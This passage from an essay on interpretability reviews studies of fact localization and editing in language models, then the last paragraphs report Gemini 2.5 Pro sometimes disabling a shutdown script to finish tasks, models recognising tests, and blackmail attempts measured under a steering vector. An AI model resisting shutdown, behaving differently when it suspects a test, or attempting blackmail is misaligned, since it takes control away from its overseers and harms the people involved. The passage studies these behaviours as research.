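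### Choosing where to edit a fact

If mechanisms help with control anywhere, one would expect them to help with editing facts, since it seems obvious that one should change a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the probability came back:

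tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

Next, they used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP layer's output matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. They repeated this at nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to only 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there.

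This result may partly reflect how well ROME works. It achieved more than 96 percent of the possible change at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Across these experiments, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

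They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer could then override what others wrote to the residual stream. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which may not be the best place to change it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the best possible edit for a given location, and showed that edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit, which is a common check on interpretability claims, is therefore little evidence that the model keeps the behaviour at the edited location.

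Later work has partly restored the link between tracing and editing. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanked-out words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The tracing and editing results matched on the best token, the last one of the subject's name. They matched only roughly on the best layers, which were early to middle, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trial.

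*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) offers the clearest case in which knowing a mechanism improved control. They argue that causal tracing mostly finds the wrong part of the mechanism. When a model names an athlete's sport, some MLP layers first look up facts about the athlete and write them to the residual stream, and later components extract the sport for the answer. Methods that measure only effects on the output tend to pick out the extraction step. Changing that step can leave the fact in place, so a different kind of question might still retrieve it.

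To find the lookup step, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they edited a similar number of parameters in places found by tracing or chosen at random, and fine-tuned the whole model. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions.

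They also tested whether the edits had removed the old facts. They retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes, then asked about the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, as much as 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten information came back, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still decode the old sport almost perfectly from early layers after the tracing-guided edits, which supported the explanation.

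This link between a two-step algorithm, probes (a top-down tool) and particular components led Guo and colleagues to predict which edits would last. The evidence is still narrow. When they edited the model so that every player of one sport played golf instead, most methods did about equally well, and retraining was a useful test on only one of their tasks. Their link also went only as far as whole MLP layers, which are far coarser units than the neurons Feucht and colleagues identified.

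### Knowing when a method will fail

Gao's argument for understanding mechanisms is mainly about new conditions, which benchmarks cover poorly. Google DeepMind recognises the problem. A lie detector that only catches a model openly planning to lie could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways that success on a proxy task might not reflect progress towards the real goal, and to change the task when they find one.

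Joshi and colleagues would rely on causal inference instead, but they cite results for both a direction and a circuit that did not carry over to new conditions. In one study, a probe detected a concept accurately, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. In another, removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit was brittle on other data. Finding a mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee that a method based on it will generalise, because the mechanism may explain the behaviour only on the inputs researchers tried.

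There are few clear cases of someone using knowledge of a mechanism to predict a failure. Guo and colleagues predicted that edits to the extraction step would not last, and Wang and colleagues predicted GPT-2 small's mistakes when both names occur twice. Park and Jo explained why their edits worked for one-word answers but often failed for longer ones. They had optimised each edit with the whole answer blanked out, but the model fills in an answer gradually, so it also encounters partly completed versions. Including these in the optimisation fixed much of the problem. However, they could explain the failure from how the model generates text, without needing a circuit.

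Christopher Potts, who worked on both causal abstraction and AxBench, defends the field's practical record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He notes, for example, that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. This is a real benefit for model design, but not for safety. Examples of a circuit making a monitor more reliable are even harder to find than examples of better control. In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

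A link between the two levels matters most for explaining why a model did something, but even then its importance depends on the question. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown had absolute priority, it always complied. They had explained the behaviour well enough to correct it without looking at any activations.

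The test-awareness vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to explain in this way. The rate of misbehaviour may have risen because the model no longer recognised the tests, or because the vector pushed it towards misbehaviour more directly. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. Comparing vectors of the same size would help, but the more direct approach is to find the components that normally recognise a test and check whether the vector works through them. Without that link, the 8 percent figure is the rate of misbehaviour under this vector, which may differ from the rate if the model took the test for real use.
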